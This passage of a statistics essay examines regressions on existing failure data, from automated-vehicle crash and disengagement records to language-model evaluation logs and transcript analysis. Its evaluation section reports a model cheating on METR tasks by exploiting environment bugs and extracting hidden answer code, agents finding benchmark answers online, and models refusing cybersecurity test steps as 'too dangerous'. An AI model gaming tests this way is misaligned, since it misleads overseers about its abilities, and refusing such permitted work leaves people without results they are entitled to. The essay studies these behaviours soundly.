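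None of these replies helps with a factor nobody has thought of. A pilot covers only the variations its designers already know about, and a new collection of slides still comes from a laboratory archive. Field records can contain failures from causes no one anticipated, even if the records don't include the cause. Testers can examine those failures to find candidate factors, then vary those factors in an experiment.

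## Regressions on vehicle crash and disengagement records

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report their crashes to the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, and companies that test in California also report to the state. Researchers therefore have thousands of recorded failures, many with details of the weather, light and type of road. They mostly lack records of the driving in which nothing went wrong.

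In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. Their regression gave automated vehicles an odds ratio of 5.25 at dawn or dusk, 1.98 when turning and 0.335 in rain. They concluded that automated vehicles are generally safer than human drivers but have more accidents at dawn or dusk and in turns.

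### Five human crashes for each automated one

Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,099 involved automated vehicles, which can drive themselves under set conditions, and 1,001 involved driver-assisted vehicles, which a human must supervise. The regression used only 548 of them, all involving automated vehicles in California. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each one with five crashes of human-driven vehicles from the state's collision database, by road type, day of the week and time of day. These came from the same location or, if it had too few, from a similar one within five miles.

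They then fitted a conditional logistic regression, which uses the recorded features of all six crashes in each group to estimate how likely each crash is to be the one that involved the automated vehicle.

chance that it is crash 1 = exp(b × x1) / [exp(b × x1) + ... + exp(b × x6)]

Here x1 to x6 are the features of the six crashes, such as rain or dusk, and the fitted coefficients b are those that make the right answers most probable. Anything the six crashes share cancels out, so a dangerous junction where they all happened cannot bias the result. A group in which all six crashes happened in dry weather does not help estimate the effect of rain.

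Unlike the case-control design described earlier, which compares failures with runs that did not fail, this study compares automated vehicles' crashes with human drivers' crashes. Its regression can therefore show how the two groups of crashes differ, but not how often either kind of vehicle crashes.

### The missing miles

The number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. Writing each count in the odds ratio this way splits it into two parts:

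odds ratio = ratio of relative crash rates × ratio of relative exposures

A fleet's relative crash rate is its rate at dusk divided by its rate at other times. Its relative exposure is its miles at dusk divided by its other miles. Each ratio divides the automated fleet's figure by the human one. Crash records supply only the product of the two ratios, so a high value can come entirely from the second. In this invented example, dusk has no effect on anyone's crash rate:

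| | Automated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Miles at dawn or dusk | 5 million | 10 million |
| Other miles | 20 million | 210 million |
| Crashes per million miles, at any hour | 2 | 4 |
| Crashes at dawn or dusk | 10 | 40 |
| Other crashes | 40 | 840 |

The odds ratio is (10/40) / (40/840) = 5.25, which equals the published value, even though the automated cars crash half as often per mile as the human drivers at every hour, including dusk. The ratio is high because the automated cars do a fifth of their driving at dusk, while the human drivers do less than a twentieth of theirs then.

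The odds ratio for rain could have a similar explanation, because a company that avoids testing in rain would appear to perform well in it. If humans drive 5% of their miles in rain and a test fleet drives 1.7%, the fleet will have an odds ratio of about 0.335 even if rain affects both equally.

Matching removes this problem if, within each matched group, both fleets do the same share of their driving in each condition. Abdel-Aty and Ding assume similar traffic patterns because they matched place and time. But a test fleet can stay off a street in the rain while other drivers keep using it. Matching on time of day does not guarantee the same light either, because six in the evening is dark in December and light in June. The matching did not include season, so a fleet that did more of its driving around the equinoxes could have more dusk crashes than its matched controls without being worse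 at dusk.

Even with equal exposures, 5.25 would mean only that dusk multiplies the crash rate of automated vehicles by 5.25 times as much as it multiplies the human rate. A fleet with a low enough daylight rate could still crash less often than human drivers at dusk.

Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge part of this, writing that they are exploring how the two kinds of accident differ, not comparing accidents with non-accidents, and that exposure is too unbalanced for a direct comparison. Yet in their abstract they present the results as differences in how often accidents occur. They suggest that low sun and shadows may confuse the sensors, which is possible, but the odds ratio is weak evidence for it.

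### Raw shares that point the other way

In the full data, 3.5% of automated and driver-assisted crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% of human crashes. Rain was present in 11% of the former and 5% of the latter. Both comparisons point in the opposite direction from the odds ratios. However, these shares pool two levels of automation, while the odds ratios concern only one. The supplement to Abdel-Aty and Ding gives separate shares for the 548 crashes in the regression, from which one can calculate raw odds ratios:

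| | Both levels | Automated only (548) | All human | Raw odds ratio, automated only | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 3.5% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Rain | 11.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.335 |
| Turning | 8.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 2.8% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.2 | 0.27 |

The results for rain no longer conflict, because the 11% came largely from driver-assisted cars, but the results for dawn and dusk still do. Automated crashes were about half as likely as human ones to happen at dawn or dusk, yet the regression estimates that these conditions multiply the odds by five. The opposite holds for entering a traffic lane, which was more common in automated crashes but lowers the odds in the regression.

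Matching can legitimately reverse a comparison, as adjusting for software version did in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. The supplement summarises all the human crashes rather than the 2,740 used as controls, so a reader cannot tell whether the matching or the other variables in the model changed 0.51 to 5.25. The 2.6% share is only 14 crashes, and the published 95% interval is 2.6 to 10.8.

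The model adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which are consequences of the conditions. Its estimate for rain therefore leaves out any effect that rain has by changing the type of crash that occurs.

The estimate for turning also uses a mixed baseline rather than all other driving. Because the model has separate terms for going straight, running off the road, entering a lane and backing, the baseline consists of vehicles that were stopped, parked, changing lanes, in the opposing lane or going the wrong way. Stopped vehicles made up 16.5% of automated crashes but only 0.2% of human ones, so an odds ratio of 1.99 against this baseline is weak evidence about whether turning is dangerous.

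Some of the published intervals are too narrow to be consistent with the published counts. In a matched model of this kind, the usual standard error of a log odds ratio is at least 1/√n, where n is the number of automated crashes with the feature. The supplement implies one fatal crash among the 548, so the standard error must be at least 1 and the 95% interval must extend at least sevenfold in each direction from the estimate. The published interval for fatal crashes, 0.057 to 0.164, extends less than twofold. The intervals for backing and entering a lane are also too narrow, but the dusk result passes this check.

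Finally, some automated vehicles crash in conventional mode, when a person is driving instead of the software. Of the 67 rear-end crashes in which an automated vehicle hit a human-driven one, 72% happened in conventional mode. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not describe removing such crashes from the matched sample. If these crashes stayed in, the regression partly compares one set of human drivers with another.

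Most published comment has concerned other points. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the data but objected that the study does not detail the systems used at each level of automation. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. This appears to contradict the earlier study's result on turning. Jang argues that the two designs answer different questions and does not try to reconcile the results. Jang lists the earlier study's mixing of automated and driver-assisted vehicles as one difference, but this applies only to its full data set, not to its matched regression.

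### Disengagement reports

Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and the Californian reports on them include mileage. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, give the full version of the analysis of Californian road tests mentioned at the start. Under the rules for their data, a company had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when the test driver needed to take control for safety. Either the car or the driver could start it. The annual reports listed the vehicle, date, place and cause of each event, as well as every vehicle's monthly mileage. For December 2017 to November 2019, the four companies they studied had these totals:

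| Company | Vehicles | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 |

Disengagement rates are hard to compare across companies because they depend heavily on when drivers decide to intervene and which interventions each company considers reportable. Statewide totals are even harder to compare. According to the supplement to Abdel-Aty and Ding, California recorded 66,049 disengagements in 2018 and 1,972 in 2019, although mileage rose by a third. The four companies in the table drove about 93% of the miles in those two years but reported fewer than 1% of the disengagements. The statewide rate therefore reflects a few small programmes with extremely high counts, and its sharp fall in 2019 is almost no evidence about the cars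 that did most of the driving.

#### Models of repeated events

A car can disengage many times, so Hong and colleagues model repeated events instead of a single pass or fail. As described at the start, a car's disengagement rate in this model is its mileage multiplied by a changing baseline. If the baseline is 0.1 per 1,000 miles and a car drives 50 miles a day, it should disengage about once every 200 days. Companies reported mileage by month, so the researchers spread each month's total evenly over its days.

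They tried four shapes for the baseline. Three have two or three parameters each and come from software engineering, where failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. The fourth is a spline, a flexible curve assembled from simple pieces. The spline fitted better for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its advantage was largest for Pony AI, whose record the simpler curves could not fit.

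Under the simpler curves, Waymo's rate fell over two years from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles, and Cruise's fell from about 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's rate fell from 10 to 0.1, but all of its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. For Zoox, the best of the simple curves stayed level at about 0.6. That curve cannot rise, but the alternatives that can rise fitted no better, so there is no sign that the choice of curve hid a deterioration.

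Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars disengage more often than others in the same fleet. They multiplied each car's rate by a random factor with an average of 1, known as a frailty, which did not improve the fit for any company. This supports using one baseline per fleet, but it cannot rule out a condition that affects all the cars together, such as a wet winter or a move to a busier district.

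#### Better software and a higher rate

Because the baseline also reflects how difficult the driving is, it can rise while the software improves. Suppose a company's cars disengage 0.1 times per 1,000 miles in dry weather and 0.5 times in rain, and that in the first year they drive only when it is dry. In the second year, better software cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.08 and 0.40. The company now trusts its cars in rain, where they drive 30% of their miles. The overall rate becomes

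0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.176

The rate has risen by 76% although the software improved in both kinds of weather.

Adding a term for rain to the model would separate the two effects, but the analyst would need each car's mileage in wet and dry weather, and the reports contain only monthly totals. The event descriptions may show how many disengagements happened in rain, but not how many miles the cars drove in it. The analyst could estimate those miles from local weather records if the cars drove as usual on wet days, but a cautious test programme might not allow that.

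### Crash rates per mile

Comparing crash counts also requires a common definition of a crash. In 2019, according to the same supplement, automated vehicles in California had 67 crashes in 2.6 million miles, or about 25 per million. Human drivers had 187,211 crashes in 351 billion miles, or 0.53 per million (the supplement prints 0.05, which does not match its own counts). The automated rate is 48 times the human rate, but companies had to report crashes with any damage, while the human figure covers only crashes with injuries or deaths.

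In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They judged 22% of 736 crashes to be definitely or possibly reportable. Their comparison of rates covers only Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to publish mileage and Waymo does so voluntarily.

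Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). The comparison uses the same urban areas and the same years, apart from a mismatch in early 2021 that made little difference. It leaves out motorways for the human drivers because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. The results differ greatly between cities:

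| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The overall human rate weights the cities by human mileage, while Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix. This makes little difference here, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage gives a benchmark of about 3.84 and a reduction of 67%. However, the average hides a large difference between cities, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. Part of this difference may come from the police records, since Arizona requires a report for damage above $300 and California only above $1,000. Austin had only two crashes, too few to support a conclusion.

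#### What remains unadjusted

Waymo's cars do not cover an urban area evenly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets may have more junctions and pedestrians but less severe crashes, so it is unclear which way this biases the comparison.

The study did not adjust for time of day either. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that these percentages do not show relative risk. Under the exposure formula, the higher share may only mean that a taxi service drives more at night. The likely size of the bias can be estimated by assuming that humans drive 20% of their miles in the dark and Waymo drives 35%. The human crash rate is then about 5.5 per million miles in the dark and 3.7 in the light. This raises the fair benchmark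 from 4.06 to 4.3 and makes the reduction about 70%, so the adjustment would slightly favour Waymo.

Other studies adjust for more factors, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises several of them. One covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes after correcting for vehicle type, road type and crashes that humans do not report. Another used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers in general and 86% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with modern assistance features, so newer cars explain little of the difference. An earlier study of claims calibrated its human benchmark by zip code, a smaller unit than an urban area.

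A human benchmark based on taxi-like driving would be closer to Waymo's work, but it can introduce other errors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises a benchmark for San Francisco ride-hail drivers because it may have counted some crashes twice, which would make the human rate too high. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that dividing by miles is not enough for a fair comparison if geography, road type and operating conditions differ.

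Injury rates are also hard to compare because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang compared sufficiently severe crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, although occupied trips may also differ in route and speed.

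#### Estimating exposure from the crashes themselves

When a company publishes no mileage, researchers can try to infer exposure from crashes in which the vehicle was hit. This method, quasi-induced exposure, assumes that a vehicle gets struck in proportion to how much it drives. Jang applied it to rear-end crashes and found that driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1, since each two-car crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

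The Waymo mileage allows a rough test of the assumption that how often cars are struck reflects how much they drive. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo cars struck another vehicle from behind in two crashes and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, Waymo's striking rate was only 0.09 times the human rate. The figures differ because Waymo cars were also struck 40% less often per mile than human drivers, so the count of struck cars understated how much they drove. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance, but the method looks accurate enough to indicate a large effect, though not to measure a small one.

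In principle, the same method could estimate exposure by condition, using the number of vehicles struck in rain as a proxy for miles driven in rain. It would fail if rain changed how often other drivers hit an automated car, for example because the car brakes earlier on wet roads.

#### Changes in what companies must report

The federal reporting rules have changed since these data were collected. Companies previously had to report any physical contact, however slight. The amended order that took effect on 16 June 2025 sets thresholds closer to those for police reports. This should make new records easier to compare with those for human drivers, but it also creates a break in the series. In a regression that spans that date, the effect of the new threshold could be mistaken for an improvement in safety, so the analysis needs either to include a term for the change or to count only crashes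 reportable under both versions.

More mileage would make crash rates in rare conditions more precise. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Even if Waymo published its mileage on wet roads, the 95% interval for a rate based on two crashes would run from about an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. Waymo has since reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, more than three times the total in the study. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, by location and by whether a human supervised the driving. That would allow comparisons with many more companies, but calculating crash rates for rain or dusk would also require mileage by weather and light.

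## Regressions on existing language-model evaluation results

In language-model evaluations, the evaluator starts every run and can store it whether it passes or fails, so the log includes the total number of runs needed to calculate a failure rate. This avoids the exposure problem in the vehicle records. The main difficulty is that the conditions in past evaluations seldom vary independently of each other.

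### Inside an evaluation log

A typical log records the model, harness, task and score, and includes a transcript of the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the system prompt and the tools. During execution, the agent repeatedly writes text, calls a tool and reads the result, sometimes for thousands of steps. The outputs are its final submission and the grader's verdict. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) adds metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. An analyst can turn any of these into a variable for a regression.

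Many of these variables are correlated. Evaluators usually test a model soon after its release, with the harness they have at the time, so newer models tend to be tested with newer harnesses. Hard tasks also tend to be long and open-ended, and developers choose the settings under which they report their own models' scores.

Suppose an evaluator has logs in which five older models averaged a 40% success rate in an old harness and five newer models averaged 70% in a new one. The 30-point difference could come from the models, the harness or both. No regression on these runs can separate the two effects, because no model ran in both harnesses.

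### One model, two harnesses

Published ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much a harness can matter. The benchmark consists of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on both finishing levels and using few actions, so they are not simple success rates.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

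The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, since the first is at the "max" setting and the second at "high". The full results cross the two factors:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
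| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The effect of effort depends strongly on the harness. Going from low to max effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 points in the Provider Adapter, where there is almost no room left to improve. An analyst whose log contained only Provider Adapter runs would conclude that effort hardly matters. The table has one score per cell and no confidence intervals, so the dip at low effort in the Standard harness may be partly chance.

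The comparison also cannot show which feature of the Provider Adapter helps, because it changes retained reasoning and compaction together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed a large gain by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the same two features. A full factorial design would need two more cells, each with only one of the features.

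According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the gap is 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

The comparison has no score for Sol in the Provider Adapter. A regression without an interaction term would estimate it by adding Astra's harness effect of 37.2 points to Sol's 7.8%, which gives 45%. If Sol's score instead tripled, as OpenAI's title suggests, it would be about 23%. That figure is rough because OpenAI's test may not match ARC Prize's exactly, but it shows how far off an additive model might be.

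Using one harness for all models removes this confounding, and ARC Prize treats the Standard results as its like-for-like comparison. However, a common harness may suit some models better than others. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' training can make their models perform worse in open-source harnesses. A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features will learn more from the Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, labelled separately.

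### Comparing public models

Many things besides the harness change from one model to the next. König and colleagues discuss studies that treat each public model as one observation, with its training choices as explanatory variables and its benchmark score as the outcome. Regressions on training choices face problems similar to those of regressions on operating conditions.

In the main example of confounding by calendar time, newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Their architecture has improved, but there is evidence that developers have also increasingly tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks. A regression that includes architecture but not training data will therefore attribute some of the effect of the data to the architecture (omitted-variable bias). Adding the release date helps only if models released at about the same time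 have different architectures.

One response is to give every model in the sample the same additional training on material relevant to the benchmark, as Dominguez-Olmedo and co-workers did. König and colleagues, who describe that study, consider the approach powerful but point out that the scores then measure how well each model adapts to the task rather than what its original training achieved.

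Small samples make it harder to adjust for confounders. Few large models have full public documentation, and developers often keep even the number of parameters secret. Describing the mix of sources in the training data can take thousands of variables by itself. Researchers therefore leave out most training choices and assume a simple formula for the rest. This makes the regression possible, but some of the omitted choices may be confounders.

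Effects can also differ between model families. For example, conclusions about which training data work best can reverse when other training settings change. Pooling several families provides more observations, but the average effect may describe none of them well. Estimating a separate effect for each family requires interaction terms, which need more models per family than are usually available.

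König and colleagues support these warnings with examples from the literature but do not reanalyse the studies, so the size of the resulting errors is unclear. The problem is easier to fix for operating conditions than for training choices, because an evaluator can run a finished model in a second harness, but most researchers cannot afford to train a frontier model twice.

### Task length and messiness

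Regressions can also relate success to features of the task. The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times. For each model they fitted a logistic regression:

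log(odds of success) = b × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the regression estimates b and h. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. Success rates averaged over the models fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with an R² of 0.83.

Real work is often messier than benchmark tasks, so the researchers also scored about 100 of the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources were limited, whether the task was novel and whether the environment was dynamic. Models did worse on messier tasks, after controlling for length. Performance improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks, so there was no sign of an interaction between messiness and time. However, a modest interaction would be hard to detect with so few tasks.

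Length is a likely confounder, because messy tasks may also be long. But messiness may itself make tasks longer, since finding missing information takes time. If so, controlling for length removes the part of messiness's effect that comes through the added length, much as controlling for a wet lens removed some of the effect of rain. The regression then estimates only whether a messy task is harder for a model than a tidy task that takes people equally long.

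Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues calculated it from successful attempts only, and people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. If those who struggled with messy tasks gave up, the recorded times for these tasks are too short. Some of the difficulty that people and models share would then look like a weakness specific to models. The times also depend on who does the work. On a set of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

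A regression can also misestimate the effect of messiness if it assumes the wrong shape for the effect of task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's later data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for the models barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although elsewhere it rises roughly in a straight line with log time. A regression that assumes a straight line throughout will predict that 30-minute tasks are much harder than 2-minute ones. If messiness also increases over that range, models will do better on the messier tasks than the line predicts, and the regression will underestimate the harm from messiness.

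Even a perfect adjustment for length would not show which of the 16 factors is responsible. About 100 tasks are too few to separate 16 factors that probably occur together, and a combined messiness score averages over them. When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, agents seemed to struggle where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for relevant information themselves, so these two factors may be responsible. A tester could vary both by adding or removing feedback and information in the same task.

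### Multilevel regression

An ordinary logistic regression ignores the dependence between repeated runs and between related tasks described earlier. A multilevel regression, also called a mixed-effects or hierarchical regression, allows for it by including these groups in the model. Nguyen and Fithian's version is, in simplified form:

log(odds of success) = ability of the model − b × difficulty of the task

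difficulty of the task = f(human time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a flexible curve. A family is a group of similar tasks, and METR's data contain 79 families. The family and task effects let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The regression models these effects as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each distribution. A task's estimated difficulty stays close to that of similar tasks when it has few runs, and depends more on its own results as the number of runs grows.

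The regression also needs a correction for repeated runs. In METR's data, all runs had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs. If runs were independent and the simpler regression were correct, the figure would be about 60%. The excess arises partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and partly because some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian therefore allow repeated runs to be correlated, which gives repeats less weight, as the design effect does.

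When tested on task families left out of the fitting, the regression predicted better than a simpler logistic regression on all 12 measures. The measures overlap, so these results are not independent. A version that kept the flexible curve but dropped the family and task effects also beat the simpler regression on all 12, so the better predictions are not clear evidence for the multilevel part. The multilevel part is useful mainly because it accounts explicitly for related tasks and repeated runs.

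Multilevel regression can also help when models attempted different tasks. If one model attempted mostly hard tasks, its raw success rate understates its ability. The regression estimates the difficulty of those tasks from other models' results and adjusts for it.

A multilevel regression accounts for the correlation between runs of the same model, but it does not remove confounding. In the example of ten models and two harnesses, suppose each model made 1,000 runs. An analyst who treats the 10,000 runs as independent will report a gap of 30 points with a standard error of about 1 point. A multilevel regression instead compares five models with five others. If the models' success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 45 points.

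The wider interval reflects chance variation better, but the estimate is still 30 points. If the harness adds 10 points and the newer models account for the other 20, even the wider interval excludes the harness's true effect. The regression assumes that differences in ability between models are unrelated to the harness, which is false here.

An analyst could instead give each model its own unrestricted coefficient (a fixed effect). The regression then could not estimate the harness's effect, which is the right outcome because no model ran in both harnesses. If even two of the ten had, the analyst could compare each one's results across the harnesses, although the difference might not apply to the other eight.

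### When cheating counts as success

The results of a regression also depend on how the evaluator defines failure. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did so more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

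METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement and says 270 hours is far beyond the range where its tasks are reliable.

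Suppose that in ten runs on a long task, a model solves two honestly, cheats in five and fails three. Its failure rate is 80% if cheating counts as failure and 30% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. Discarding selects runs by what the model did in them, so it isn't neutral. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon.

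This field normally counts cheating as failure, because the model has not done what the task required. A company that needs working software has no use for a leaked answer. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability whenever it could not have solved the task honestly.

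METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats. The treatment of cheating can therefore reverse a comparison of conditions. Suppose that in ten runs with one harness, a model solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. In ten runs with a second harness, the same model solves five honestly, fails five and never cheats. Its failure rate with the second harness is 50% under either definition. The first harness is worse, at 80%, if cheating counts as a failure, and better, at 30%, if it counts as a success. An analyst who has only the scores cannot check which definition they reflect.

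### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts is the main way to find such problems in existing results. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need transcripts to judge whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to practical use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous. Their examples include scores that were too high because agents found benchmark answers online, and scores that were too low because of missing tools or overly strict graders.

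Their own case study uses the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and must follow company policy. They examined runs by 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average chance of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

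These two averages imply that the excluded tasks averaged only 1.6%, so almost no agent passed them consistently. Broken tasks would produce such a low average, but Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the overall average even if some are merely hard. They also looked for tasks on which more capable agents did worse, which is a better sign of a fault, and checked each task by hand. They later learned that another team had found many of the same faults, which makes their finding more credible.

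Transcripts can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo broke policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tasks, although their benchmark scores were roughly equal. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate this ratio precisely, but an airline choosing between the models would want to know about the difference.

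Dubois and colleagues describe a low score that partly reflected refusals. They tested models ten times on each of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the results were unexpectedly poor. They read some of the transcripts and found that models sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories. It agreed with human labels 99.0% of the time, though only one researcher did the labelling.

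A refusal is a failure for the user, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking for faults in the environment before studying the model's behaviour, because a missing tool can confound a measurement of capability. Unless these cases are separated, a regression of scores on task type would treat refusals, missing tools and real mistakes as the same outcome.

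Comparing the causes of failure between models also needs care. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and attributed 8 of 31 by GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by the newer model o1 to giving up too early. These counts do not show that o1 gives up more readily, because o1 solved more of the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both models and include the successful runs.

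After labelling the transcripts, an analyst can relate the labels to the scores. Kirgis and colleagues suggest first counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, for example, it has not inflated the score much. They then suggest calculating a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the behaviour divided by the rate without it. With enough data, they recommend multilevel regression to account for differences between benchmarks, tasks and models. Dubois and colleagues also recommend multilevel models, but this is not independent support because four researchers worked on both papers.

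Even with these controls, Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experimental or "pseudo-experimental" design. This advice is especially important for behaviour that arises during a run. Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 60% of the runs in which it writes tests for its code and in 40% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.5. The agent may write more tests on easy tasks, and a multilevel regression can largely account for this by comparing runs of the same task. But if the agent writes tests only once its code is nearly working, the tests are a sign that the run was already going well, and the regression will show an association between tests and success even if the tests did not contribute to it.

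The evaluator could find out by randomly choosing half of the runs and telling the agent to write tests in those. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of the instruction, which may be smaller than the effect of the tests if the agent sometimes ignores the instruction.

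## Studies that set experimental and observational answers side by side

A few researchers have studied the same question using both an experiment and existing data, which shows how much the two answers can differ. The most complete example involving an AI system concerns gender classifiers, programs that judge from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

### The parliamentarians

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The classifiers gave the wrong gender for these percentages of each group:

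| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 0.3 |

Among women, the failure rate is 19 to 29 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin, while among men the difference is at most 12 points. Many readers concluded that the classifiers had trouble with dark skin, especially on women's faces.

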